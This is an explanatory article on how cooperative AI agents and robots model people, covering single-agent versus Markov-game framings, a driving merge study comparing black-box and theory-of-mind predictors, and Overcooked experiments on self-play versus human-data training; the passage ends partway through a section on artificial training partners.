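# Human models in cooperative AI: treating people as environment or as agents, and how detailed the models should be

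## What does it mean to treat a person as part of the environment, or as an agent?

In artificial intelligence, a human model is a policy or predictor that stands in for a person while an AI agent trains, plans or is tested. Designers need one wherever a machine acts alongside people, because the result depends partly on what the person does next, which the machine does not control. For example, a self-driving car has to merge in front of another driver, a household robot lifts one end of a table while its owner lifts the other, or a chatbot helps a customer who may change their mind halfway through.

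Some designers let the machine learn from interaction alone, so people affect its learning much as friction or weather does. Researchers call this treating people as part of the environment. Other designers give the machine a model of people, which may be a statistical predictor of their actions or a theory that they have goals and choose means to reach them. A model that includes goals treats people as agents. Mathematically, people can be treated as both at once.

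### States, actions and a second player

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards, usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state s, which contains everything about the past that still matters for the future. The agent takes an action a, receives a reward (a number that measures success at the task) and finds the world in a new state s′. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The policy π(a | s) is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and gives the probability of each action in each state. Solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted.

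By convention, the environment includes everything that the agent cannot change at will. A robot's environment therefore includes its own motors and the people around it. But people choose actions too, and a two-player version of the framework, known as a Markov game or multi-agent Markov decision process, represents their choices explicitly. The robot takes action a_R, the human takes action a_H, and T(s′ | s, a_R, a_H) is the probability that the state changes from s to s′ given both actions. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a test bed of this kind from the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, each has six possible actions, and every soup they deliver earns both of them 20 points. One cook's step towards the pot fails if the other cook is standing in the way.

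If engineers controlled both cooks, they could search for the best pair of policies. When a person plays one of the cooks, engineers control only the other. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* that the game framework alone leaves it unclear what the AI cook should maximise in this case. To decide, engineers have to assume something about the person's policy.

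### How a person becomes part of the environment

Suppose the person follows a fixed policy π_H(a_H | s). The robot can then average over everything the person might do:

```
P(s′ | s, a_R) = Σ π_H(a_H | s) · T(s′ | s, a_R, a_H)
                 (sum over all human actions a_H)
```

The probability of reaching s′ is the sum, over all human actions, of the probability that the person takes the action times the probability that the action leads to s′. This gives an ordinary single-agent transition function, in which the human action no longer appears. The reward is averaged in the same way, so r(s, a_R) is the sum of π_H(a_H | s) · r(s, a_R, a_H) over all human actions. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) describes the other players, seen from one agent's side, as "part of the transition dynamics of the environment". Any single-agent learning method now applies. Game theory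 calls the solution the best response, which is the policy that earns the most against a given, fixed partner policy.

The person in this sum need not be simple. The probabilities in π_H may come from habit, careful thought or a coin toss. But the policy must stay fixed and depend only on s, and real people violate both conditions.

People differ, so Liang and colleagues use a hidden variable z to represent a partner's style, skill or reaction speed. Each value of z has its own human policy and therefore its own transition function, and the agent looks for the policy with the best average reward over all values of z. *Moving Out* (2025), a study of people and AI agents that move objects together, likewise assumes that the real partner's policy comes from an unknown distribution, and the agent has to generalise to that policy from limited data.

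People also have intentions and beliefs that can't be observed directly. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) adds the person's internal state to the physical state. The transition function then covers the person's next action, its physical effect, what both sides observe, and how the person's internal state changes in response. In the paper's example, a passenger has asked an AI driver for a vegan restaurant but will grab the wheel and stop for a doughnut if the route passes too close to the shop. An AI with the right model can avoid this by taking a detour that adds two time steps. The passenger has preferences, a bias and the power to overrule the machine, but is still modeled entirely as part of the environment, so the AI's uncertainty about the passenger is part of its uncertainty about how the world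 works.

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) faced a harder case in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction). Their simulated human driver reacted to the robot car's planned path as well as to what the car had already done. The environment therefore changed whenever the robot's policy changed, which the standard framework does not allow. To get around this during model-free training, they had the simulated driver respond to a robot plan computed on the assumption that the human would hold a constant speed. A similar problem arises when people learn from the robot over days or weeks, as a later section discusses.

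### A robot at a doorway

An invented example shows what can go wrong with the human policy. A robot and a person approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. The robot can wait, which earns it 4 points, or edge forward. If it edges forward and the person gives way, the robot passes first and earns 10 points; if the person does not give way, they clash and the robot loses 10. People give way 20% of the time when the robot waits and 90% of the time when it edges forward.

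If the robot predicts a 20% chance that the person will give way, going is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6. Waiting is worth 4, so the robot waits. If it predicts a 90% chance, going is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, so the robot goes. Going is better than waiting whenever the chance of the person giving way exceeds 70%.

The 20% figure accurately describes how people behave in front of a robot that waits, but it is an error to use it to evaluate an action that would change their behavior. More data will not help if the robot always waits, because it will only observe people facing a waiting robot and the estimate will stay at 20%. Pooling data from both actions helps little. If the robot had edged forward in half of the recorded encounters, people would have given way in 55% of them overall. Going would then appear to be worth 1, and the robot would still wait. To guide the robot's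 choice, the prediction must depend on which action the robot takes.

In the formula above, the person's policy depends only on the state because both players move at the same time. The robot's action therefore affects the person one step later. For example, the robot moves forward a little, which changes the state, and the person then responds to the new state. A planner that treats the whole encounter as a single decision has to condition the human policy directly on the robot's action, as π_H(a_H | s, a_R).

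*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) describes the freezing robot problem, in which a conventional planner classifies every path forward as unsafe beyond a certain crowd density, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. The paper proposes a predictor that models people and the robot as making room for each other. In 488 runs through dense crowds, the best version did about as well as human operators with a remote control, at densities of nearly 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that assumed nobody would make way, which seems more cautious, behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

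*SICNav* (2023) attributes the problem to predicting before planning. A predict-then-plan robot forecasts where people will walk, then plans a path around that forecast, which stays the same whatever path the robot picks. *SICNav* instead recomputes people's best reactions each time its optimiser adjusts the robot's path.

In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) measured how much such conditioning improves the accuracy of driving forecasts. They trained one neural network on 19 million recorded traffic scenarios to forecast a vehicle's path, either with or without another vehicle's future path as an extra input. The extra input reduced the main error measure, an average distance weighted by the probability of each forecast, from 3.486 to 3.142, or about 10%. The error of the closest of the six most likely forecasts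 fell by only about 3%. Both sets of forecasts therefore contained roughly the right options, and the other vehicle's path mostly helped to rank them.

Some of that 10% may come from hindsight. In recorded traffic, a car's path already contains its reactions to the other driver, so it reveals part of what the network is supposed to predict. A planner has to predict what the driver would do if the car took a certain path regardless of the driver's actions. Measuring the planning itself is therefore more informative. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) tested different predictors in the same planner on the same scenes. The predictor that received the car's own plan led to better planning than the one that did not.

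The influence need not make the robot bolder. *AToM* (2025) also includes a doorway example, in which the robot goes first because of a false prediction and collides with a person. When the predictor infers that the person means to go first, the robot waits.

According to *INTERACT* (2026), most trajectory predictors still forecast from past motion alone, without the car's planned actions, which limits their use for planning. Other systems do condition their predictions on the robot's action, but *CARE* (2026) notes that a safety filter often changes a command before the motors carry it out. The prediction is then based on a command that the robot never executes.

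### Three choices that are easy to confuse

"Environment or agent?" bundles together several design decisions that engineers can make independently.

Agents differ in whether they predict the person at all. A model-free agent doesn't. It tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that bring more reward. A model-free robot at the doorway never estimates how often people give way. It tries waiting and going, finds that their average rewards are about 4 and 8, and goes. It also clashes with one person in ten while learning, which is a reason to do such learning in simulation. A model-based agent first predicts what will happen, then picks the action with the best predicted outcome.

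A network trained by a "model-free" method may still contain predictions, because the term describes only how the agent learned. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined driving policies with linear probes, simple readouts that recover a quantity from a network's internal activity. The researchers altered the internal representation of where a nearby vehicle was heading and checked whether the car's own plan changed. The plan changed in 37 of 58 cases for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and in 36 of 59 for one trained to imitate recorded driving. Both policies had formed predictions of other vehicles that affected what they did, though the plan sometimes stayed sound even when the prediction was poor.

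Human models also differ in how they are structured, and Swamy and colleagues contrast two kinds. A black-box model is fitted to data to predict human actions, with no assumption about why people act. Theirs was a small neural network that predicted the human's plan from the recent history, the positions of both cars and the robot's plan. A theory-of-mind model explains actions by goals, beliefs and some degree of rationality. In their version, the human driver maximises a weighted sum of features, such as progress along the road and distance from other cars. The robot learns the weights through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain the driver's behaviour. Both models took the robot's plan as an input, so a system can account for how people react to the robot, as in the doorway example, without any theory of mind.

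*Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, which includes a pedestrian but not a falling rock. If the doorway were widened so that two people could walk through side by side, people would stop giving way because they would no longer need to. This change can't be predicted from a table of how often people yielded at the narrow door, but it can be predicted from a model in which people want to get through and dislike collisions, provided the model has those goals right. The driving comparison in the next section examines whether this advantage of modelling goals remains when the goals are somewhat wrong. Either way, the model outputs a probability for each human action, which fits into the same sum as any other π_H.

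The remaining choice is the source of the knowledge, which can be records of human behaviour, assumptions that the designers supply beforehand, or live interaction with the person. The most common way to use records is behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning of a policy from recorded human actions. The program is given a situation and learns to output the human's action, as an image classifier learns to output a label. Carroll and colleagues cloned *Overcooked* players from about 16 recorded games per kitchen layout.

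Self-play is the other extreme and needs no human data. The agent trains with copies of itself as partners, which implicitly assumes that people will act as the agent does. This can produce private conventions. Carroll and colleagues recount that agents trained together on the cooperative card game Hanabi learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that a partner's newest card was playable, which no human would guess. Yang and colleagues combine self-play with human data. They start a human model from a self-play policy, assuming that people act closer to optimally than at random, and then adjust it with the data.

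The table sorts the designs so far by these choices.

| Design | Where the human model sits | Structure of the model | Source of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free driver (Swamy and colleagues) | Nowhere | None | Trial and error |
| Black-box planner (Swamy and colleagues) | In the planner | Neural network | Recorded or live driving |
| Theory-of-mind planner (Swamy and colleagues) | In the planner | Reward maximiser with unknown weights | Assumed goals, recorded driving |
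| Cook with a cloned partner (Carroll and colleagues) | In the training environment | Cloned policy | Recorded human games |
| Self-play | In the training environment | Copy of the agent | Assumption that people act like the agent |
| AI driver with a tempted passenger (Çelikok and colleagues) | In the agent's model of the world | Biased decision-maker with an internal state | Cognitive science, live interaction |

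The AI cook with a cloned partner best shows that a person can be modeled and still be treated as part of the environment. Carroll and colleagues placed the cloned human, a model of a person, inside the simulated kitchen and treated its choice of action as part of the kitchen's dynamics. They then trained the AI cook with an ordinary model-free algorithm, which never predicts a human action. In training, the partner's actions show up only as changes in the kitchen, but the AI cook still learns a best response to the human model.

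### When the model leaves familiar ground

A policy trained with a human model is a best response to that model, so how well it works with real people depends on how closely the model matches them. The mismatch usually comes from distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it encounters in use. A cloned policy learns only from situations that human players reached. One odd action can take it somewhere no human player went, where it has nothing to imitate and makes more errors, which take it further away still. Swamy and colleagues cite the standard result that a predictor with error rate ε on familiar data can accumulate errors of order εT² over T steps, so doubling the length of the interaction can quadruple the error. The cloned cooks had this problem. They sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, and the researchers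 added a rule that made a stuck cook take a random action.

Training a best response to a human model makes the model's errors more harmful, because the learning algorithm maximizes reward in the simulation, including reward that comes from those errors. Yang and colleagues note that this creates an incentive to exploit the model's biases by steering into situations that two humans playing together would not have produced. If a cloned partner wrongly hands over every dish in some odd corner of the kitchen, the AI cook will learn to go to that corner, even though real partners won't do the same there.

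Self-play suffers from a different kind of distribution shift, in which the partner is unfamiliar. Liang and colleagues observe that when a human follows a different strategy, the agent keeps using the convention it formed in training instead of adapting. Researchers therefore test for zero-shot coordination, the ability to work well from the first encounter with a partner the agent never trained with.

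The obvious remedy is to gather new data while the agent acts, refit the human model and repeat. This brings the data closer to the situations the agent creates. But people then have to interact with the agent while its model is still bad, which Swamy and colleagues flag as a safety concern. The model may also stay bad if the agent never tries the action whose effect on people it most needs to learn, as with the robot that always waits at the door.

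## What does an agent gain by assuming that people pursue goals?

A robot that always waits at the door never learns that people would let it through. But if it assumes that people want to avoid collisions, it can infer that they would give way without ever having tried going first. In a simulated driving study published in 2019 and revised in 2020, Swamy and colleagues measured how much such an assumption helps and how much of the benefit remains when the assumption is wrong. As far as they knew, nobody had yet compared model-free, black-box and theory-of-mind methods for interacting with people. The study predates today's large traffic predictors, so its numbers are dated, but the problems it exposed still appear in work from 2026.

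### A merge that depends on the other driver

The robot car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, so the car has to move left. A human driver comes up from behind, in the middle or the left lane. The robot can let the human pass and merge behind, or it can merge in front and count on the human to make room. Merging in front gives the robot a higher reward, because the reward includes forward progress.

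The researchers chose the merge task after an earlier task, in which the robot drove up behind the human to get them to leave the lane, had failed to show a difference between the methods. Almost any prediction, right or wrong, had the human leaving the lane and so produced the right plan. In the merge task, a robot does well only if its model captures the robot's influence on the human.

The human driver was also a program. At each step it used its knowledge of the robot car's plan to plan five steps ahead, then took the first action of its best plan. It weighed its distance from the robot car, its distance from the lane edges, its forward progress, the smoothness of its driving and whether it stayed on the road. The researchers tuned these weights until the driving looked natural. A simulated driver is a poor substitute for a real one, but it let the researchers compare the models with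 a driver whose decision process they knew.

### Two nested optimisations

The theory-of-mind learner assumed a driver of exactly this kind and lacked only the weights, which it inferred from recorded driving. It then solved two problems, one inside the other:

```
u_H*(u_R; θ) = the human plan u_H that maximises R_H(x_H, x_R, u_H, u_R; θ)

u_R*(θ)      = the robot plan u_R that maximises R_R(x_R, x_H, u_R, u_H*(u_R; θ))
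```

Here x_H and x_R are the states of the two cars, θ is the list of weights, and R_H and R_R are the rewards that the human and the robot collect over the planning period. The first line gives the human's best plan for any plan the robot might adopt. The second line gives the robot's best plan, given that the human will respond in this way.

Two drivers could reason about each other forever, each thinking about what the other thinks. The first line of work avoids this by assuming that the human already knows the robot's plan. The researchers call this a very strong assumption, since it amounts to mind reading.

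The black-box learners kept the second line but replaced u_H* with the output of a small neural network. Three versions differed only in their training data. The model-free learner used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that shifts the policy in small steps towards actions that earned more reward.

| Learner | What it learned from | Result in the merge task |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | A human driving alone, then a human near a car at constant speed | Merged in front from the start, and improved with data |
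| Black box, prior data | The same recordings | Kept merging behind |
| Black box, own interactions | A human driving alone, then the robot's own encounters, with repeated refitting | Kept merging behind |
| Black box, idealised exploration | Own encounters, mixed with those of a robot that already planned optimally | Similar reward to theory of mind, with about ten times the data |
| Model-free (PPO) | Trial and error | Lower reward, with several orders of magnitude more data |

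PPO's poor result is weak evidence about human models, because the other learners knew the physics of the cars and could plan ahead while driving, whereas PPO had to learn everything from rewards. PPO also explored by adding random noise to the controls, even though the task needs precise steering. A later section covers model-free learning and explicit prediction in Minecraft.

### The exploration trap

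Before meeting the robot, the black-box and theory-of-mind models both trained on a human driving alone, and their predictions were nearly the same. The robot's plans nevertheless differed from the first encounter. The planner improves a plan by making small adjustments and checking what each one does to the reward:

```
change in R_R = direct effect of the adjustment
              + effect of the human's response to the adjustment
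```

The network was trained on humans driving alone, so it learned nothing about how they respond to other cars. Its predictions hardly changed when the robot's plan changed, so the planner found no benefit in merging in front and let the human pass. The theory-of-mind model included a term for keeping away from other cars, and training had given that term a nonzero weight. The model therefore predicted that the human would slow down when the robot moved in, and the planner found the merge.

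The network still failed when it was given recordings of a human near a car at constant speed. These recordings showed only mild reactions, and the network failed to extrapolate from them to the strong reaction that a merge provokes. The theory-of-mind model could, because the same wish to keep a distance produces a mild response when the cars are far apart and a strong one when they are close.

More surprisingly, learning from the robot's own encounters also failed. The robot began by letting the human pass, so none of its encounters included a human making room for a merge. After being refit to those encounters, the network still predicted that the human would not make room, so the robot let the next human pass too.

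The idealised learner avoided this problem because the researchers gave it data from a robot that planned with the true human model, the same model the learner was supposed to learn. They admit that this is a kind of cheating. In practice, recordings of people merging in front of other people might work instead, if a good robot would drive much as they do. Even with the robot's data, the idealised learner still let the human pass first on average, according to the paper's description of its trajectories.

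Assuming that people pursue goals does not guarantee that an agent avoids this failure. The researchers concede that a theory-of-mind learner with a different starting point, trained on data that contained no influence, would have behaved like the black boxes. Even its own encounters might not have corrected it. The advantage in this task therefore came from the specific assumption that drivers avoid other cars, which happened to be true and relevant.

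### Errors that compound

Prediction errors can also compound within a single encounter, as the previous section described. The εT² figure follows from a worst case in which one wrong step makes every later prediction wrong. In an encounter of length T, an error at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps, counting step t itself. With an error rate of ε, summing over t gives at most ε × T(T + 1)/2 wrong steps, or roughly half of εT².

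With an error rate of 1%, the worst case is about 13 wrong steps out of 50, or about 51 out of 100. If errors did not spread, the expected numbers would be 0.5 and 1. Swamy and colleagues take the figure from 2011 work on imitation learning by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell.

Refitting the black-box model to data from the robot's own encounters, the usual remedy, did not help in the merge task. Retraining adds data from situations the robot enters by mistake, but it can't add data about a merge the robot never attempts.

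Compounding errors may still cause failures in current systems. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) proposes them, under the name "snowball effect", as one reason a planner can stay close to recorded human driving and still fail once it controls the car.

### Eight drivers who broke the assumptions

Up to this point, the theory-of-mind learner's assumptions about the simulated human had been correct. Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated human in eight ways without changing the robot's assumptions.

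| Simulated driver | What changed |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Could not see cars in its blind spots |
| Over-cautious | Swerved out of its lane as soon as the robot angled slightly towards it |
| Short-sighted | Planned one step ahead instead of five |
| Direction-sensitive | Minded cars in its own lane more than cars beside it |
| Limited control | Had half the normal limits on acceleration and turning |
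| Blind-spot-averse | Sped up or slowed down to keep other cars out of its blind spots |
| Panicking | Had limited control, and stopped if a car came within two car lengths behind |
| Aggressive | Tried to get in front of the robot instead of keeping away |

Even under the best conditions for the black-box learner, with data from the idealised distribution, the theory-of-mind learner did better at first. With enough data, the black-box learner matched it for most of the drivers but never surpassed it.

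Some of this robustness was luck, because several changes made the human slower. That made merging in front easier, so a robot that always expected to merge did well without learning anything new. A robot using a theory-of-mind model trained on the original driver even earned more reward with the short-sighted, panicking and limited-control drivers than with the original. The black-box model transferred worse, because these drivers produced situations unlike those in its training data.

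### When a wrong prediction gives a better plan

The aggressive driver produced the strangest result. The theory-of-mind model overestimated how much this driver would slow down for the merge. The robot using it still got more reward than the robot using the black box, even though its model of the driver was worse. Giving the black box more data about the driver did not improve its robot's reward.

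The cause was the planner's short horizon, an error that a wrong prediction can cancel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging in front of an aggressive driver loses 2 points within the planning period and gains 5 points of progress afterwards, while waiting scores 0. If the planner predicts the driver accurately, it counts only the 2 lost points and waits. If it wrongly predicts that the driver will brake, it might value the merge at +1, so it merges and ends up with 3 points overall. With a longer horizon, the accurate prediction would also lead it to merge.

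The robot also did better only by the standard of the reward function the researchers wrote. It did so by cutting in on a driver who was trying to stay in front, which a passenger might not consider good driving.

Swamy and colleagues draw narrow conclusions. They tested one version of theory of mind on one task, without real people, and the pre-training gave theory of mind a large head start. In another task, wrong assumptions might combine badly with a short-sighted planner. They expect a black-box model to eventually perform better on average if it gets enough data of the right kind.

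Their finding that better predictions need not give better plans has held up well. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) paired several neural predictors with two planners in 50 interactive scenes from nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded driving. They also tested an oracle that supplied the other vehicles' true future paths. How the planner used a forecast could matter more than the forecast's accuracy. One planner used only the most likely forecast and collided in 12% of scenes even with the oracle. The other kept contingency plans for several possible futures and collided in 2%.

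With the contingency planner, a predictor with 86% of its parameters removed scored 0.850 out of 1, against 0.818 for the full version and 0.837 for the most accurate network. One collision can shift an average score by up to 0.02, so the ranking of the networks is uncertain. A crude predictor that extrapolated each vehicle's current motion scored only 0.748, so accuracy did matter up to a point. With the simpler planner, the crude predictor matched the best networks. That planner did worst when forecasts kept jumping between different futures, which made it replan constantly. Other traffic followed its recorded paths whatever the car did, so these results don't test how well a predictor anticipates the car's influence on other drivers, the part of prediction that mattered most in the merge task.

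A similar gap appears when researchers score whole planners against recorded human driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that these tests put the planner in situations an expert driver reached, not the ones its own driving would lead to. The tests also penalise sensible alternatives to what the expert did. Scores that check for collisions, progress and staying on the road do better than distance from the recorded path. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a score combining these three checks ranked planners much as simulated driving did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though only eight planners had complete data.

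### Do newer comparisons show the same pattern?

None of the 2025 and 2026 comparisons below tests the tenfold saving directly, because none compares goal-based and black-box models on equal amounts of data as those amounts grow. They do suggest that black-box predictors no longer have to get stuck, provided their data include people reacting to one another.

Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, used one learned traffic predictor and one planning method in several ways. When the forecasts ignored the robot car's plan, the car completed 37.5% of its merges into an occupied lane. When the planner forecast a range of reactions to each plan it considered, the car completed 75%. The predictor contains no explicit goals. Drivers often make room for each other in real traffic, so large recordings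 of it can plausibly supply what the 2019 network lacked.

The full method also favoured moves that would reveal the other driver's intentions. If the car edges towards the next lane, the driver there either yields or keeps going. After either reaction, the forecasts differ less, which lowers the estimated risk of the remaining plans. This partly addresses the exploration trap, but it requires a predictor that already includes both reactions.

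Modeling the car's influence on other drivers also created a new danger. In merges from an on-ramp, three simpler versions of the method that conditioned their forecasts on the car's own plan each collided in 3 to 5 of 20 runs, because the forecasts overestimated how much other drivers would yield. The version that did not model influence collided in 2 runs, and the full method in none. The other drivers were simulated, and these differences amount to only a few runs.

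Black-box models trained on too few examples of people reacting still fail as they did in 2019. Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested models that generate driving video in response to a car's movements. Neighbouring cars yielded to forced cut-ins only 12.5% of the time in an existing model, Vista, but 82% of the time in *CausalDrive*, whose training clips carry labels for interactions such as yielding. A text prompt had asked for "polite" traffic, so the 82% doesn't estimate how often real drivers yield. But the result shows that suitable data can provide some of the benefit of assuming that people pursue goals. A fifth of the labelled clips came from a simulator, because recordings of competent drivers contain few collisions.

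*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted a game to 819 vehicles recorded in Washington, D.C. In the game, each driver pursues their own goals and anticipates the others. Given only the routes of 96 further vehicles, the game predicted their positions with an average error of 7.42 metres, compared with 8.03 metres for a model based on inverse reinforcement learning and 11.69 metres for a rule-based traffic simulator. When the models were also given each vehicle's endpoint, their position errors did not differ significantly. The study did not test a neural black box, so the result favours one way of modelling goals over others.

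The model assumed from the start that drivers avoid collisions, but the researchers could not estimate from the recordings how strongly drivers avoid crossing traffic, because the recorded cars rarely came near each other. The relevant term acts within about 3 metres, while the typical predicted separation was 9 to 13 metres. When the researchers simulated much tighter conflicts, 43% ended in a collision. Setting the weights for this term and for steering by hand cut this to 12%, and a stiffer barrier between vehicles eliminated the remaining collisions.

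Learning the goals from data can still make a large difference. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) predicted when drivers on German highways would cut into a tight gap. Up to 51.0% of the learned models' predicted cut-ins took place, compared with 4.4% for an earlier game model whose goals came from fixed physical formulas. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the earlier model was designed for lane changes in general. Song tested only prediction, without a planner.

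Swamy and colleagues had hoped for hybrids that would rely on goals when data are scarce and on flexible learning when they are plentiful. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, built a hybrid of a different kind. A neural network proposes five possible paths for each neighbouring car. A game then adjusts the weight of each path over ten rounds:

```
new weight = old weight × exp(c × reward)
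```

The reward is higher for paths that make progress and avoid the other cars' likely paths. The factor c measures how well the game fits that neighbour's recent movement, compared with the network alone. If the neighbour does not act as the game predicts, c falls and the planner relies more on the network's original forecast.

Reasoning about goals helped when drivers had to negotiate. In 30 lane-change scenes with learned traffic, the hybrid scored 70.0, against 63.4 for a planner that chose from the same proposals without modelling interaction. In randomly chosen everyday scenes, where drivers did not have to negotiate, the hybrid did slightly worse, scoring 86.5 against 89.5.

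The hybrid also did worse when the researchers swapped in a more interactive predictor, a network that forecasts all cars jointly. Its score on a set of difficult scenes fell from 55.6 to 49.4. They suggest that who goes first is already set in a joint forecast, which leaves the planner less to negotiate. This remains a conjecture because the two networks also differ in other ways.

The evidence outside driving is more limited. In simulated encounters between a robot and pedestrians, the goal-based predictor in *AToM* had lower errors than four alternatives. In the doorway test, a robot using a standard model that treats pedestrians as particles pushed and pulled by forces collided in 7 of 15 rounds. But *AToM* kept adjusting to each person, while the two neural predictors were not updated after training, so part of its advantage may come from adaptation. Ten volunteers later walked through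 a real doorway with the robot 20 times each without a collision, but this test included no other predictor for comparison.

Wrong assumptions can also do more harm than they did in 2019. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (2025) describes two simulated automated cars in a lane merge, each trying to infer how aggressive the other is. Each at first believes the other is cautious. When each car treated the other as an expert with nothing left to learn, both inferred the wrong level of aggressiveness and they collided. When each allowed for the other's learning, the merging car yielded in time. The researchers chose this case to expose the failure, so it doesn't show how often such crashes would happen. A later section covers errors in inferred goals more fully.

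## Does an agent that cooperates with people need human data?

The driving models in the previous section learned from recordings of people or from the robot's encounters with them. Self-play needs neither, and programs trained this way have beaten human experts at Go and the video game Dota 2. Carroll and colleagues argue that this success depends on the games being competitive, and that self-play becomes unreliable when players share a goal.

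### Why self-play works against people but can fail with them

Two small decision trees illustrate the difference. In the competitive tree, one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent expects the human to choose whatever hurts it most, so it takes the branch where the worst outcome is 3 points. The human makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both players receive the same reward. The agent expects the human to help it reach the best outcome, worth 8, so it takes the branch that leads there. The human again makes a mistake, and both players get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

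The same asymmetry holds in general. Let V(π, μ) be the agent's expected reward when it follows policy π and the other player follows μ. Suppose self-play has settled on a pair of policies, π* and μ*, that neither player can improve on by changing alone. Then:

```
competitive game:  V(π*, μ) ≥ V(π*, μ*)   for every opponent μ
cooperative game:  V(π*, μ) ≤ V(π*, μ*)   for every partner μ
```

In a competitive game, μ* is already the most damaging reply to π*, so the agent scores at least as well against an unfamiliar opponent as it did in training. But in a cooperative game, μ* is the most helpful reply, so the agent can score no higher with real partners than it did in training, and may score far lower.

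*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) adds that competition keeps training varied, because each side gets more reward by finding new weaknesses in the other. Two cooperating copies that have found a good routine have no incentive to try another.

Teams that mixed people with self-play agents have done well in Dota 2 and Capture the Flag. But Carroll and colleagues suspect that the agents' individual skill, more than their coordination, may explain those results.

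Human data is most useful when the agent has to commit to an action before it has seen the person do anything. Suppose two walkers meet head-on in a corridor. They earn 1 point if they pass and 0 if they bump into each other, and 80% of people keep right. An agent that learned to keep left by practising with copies of itself scores 1 in training and 0.2 with people. Recordings of people would teach it to keep right, which would raise its score to 0.8. But an agent that had practised with walkers who keep left and walkers who keep right, and could see which way the person was leaning, would score close to 1 without any recordings.

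### The *Overcooked* study

Carroll and colleagues designed their *Overcooked* kitchens to make coordination hard. In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a narrow loop and block each other unless they agree on a direction. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates them and neither can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the central counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

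For each kitchen, the researchers split recordings of about 16 two-person games into halves and trained a clone, a model that imitates human play, on each half. They used one clone as the agent's training partner and held out the other as the proxy human, which replaced real people in tests of the agent. The agent trained in self-play at first and then gradually switched to the cloned partner, because agents that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the work.

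Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the proxy human, where they struggled to match even a clone that only imitated human play. The agent trained with the clone did better than both the self-play agents and the clone, but worse than an agent trained with the proxy itself.

Sixty people recruited online then each played all five kitchens with an agent trained through self-play, in a small population of agents, or with the clone. The type of agent had a significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01, where F compares the differences between agent types with the remaining variation in scores). The clone-trained agent beat both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01), and in some kitchens people paired with it outscored pairs of people.

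The self-play agents were inflexible. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the human filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually moved in only one direction for each part of the task and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots and often adapted to the route the human chose.

### Where the cloned human fell short

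The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents. It also depended partly on the exclusion of 41 games, in which people did nothing, left early or deliberately got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was no longer statistically significant (p = .06).

The clone-trained agent outperformed the alternatives in three kitchens and was roughly level with the best of them in the other two, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In those two, the clones were poor models of people, so the agent had learned to expect behavior that its human partners didn't show.

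A slightly wrong human model did far more damage to an agent that planned with it. The researchers tested this in two kitchens with a planner that computed nearly the best actions for a known partner policy. To keep the calculation manageable, they made the clones deterministic, so each always took its most likely action. The planner did well when it used the proxy human as its model, but when it used the other clone, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. The two clones were trained on halves of the same set of recordings, so a real person would probably have differed from the planner's model more than the proxy did.

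Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their main result. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so training with one might help only because the agent meets more situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely because population training, which was supposed to make agents more robust, had not helped. The planners also did badly when they expected the wrong partner, even though they could handle any situation. But the population had only three members, which trained with one another and could all settle on the same habits. They suggested that training a single self-play agent on many different kitchens would be a better test.

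### A crowd of artificial partners

If variety is what matters, artificial partners can supply it. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) proposed a method called Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first trained 32 agents separately in self-play, starting from different random network weights so that the agents could arrive at different conventions. They saved each agent before training, halfway to its final score and at the end, which gave them 96 partners of varying skill. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent to earn the highest average reward with them. Since the partners could no longer learn, the new agent had to do all the adapting.

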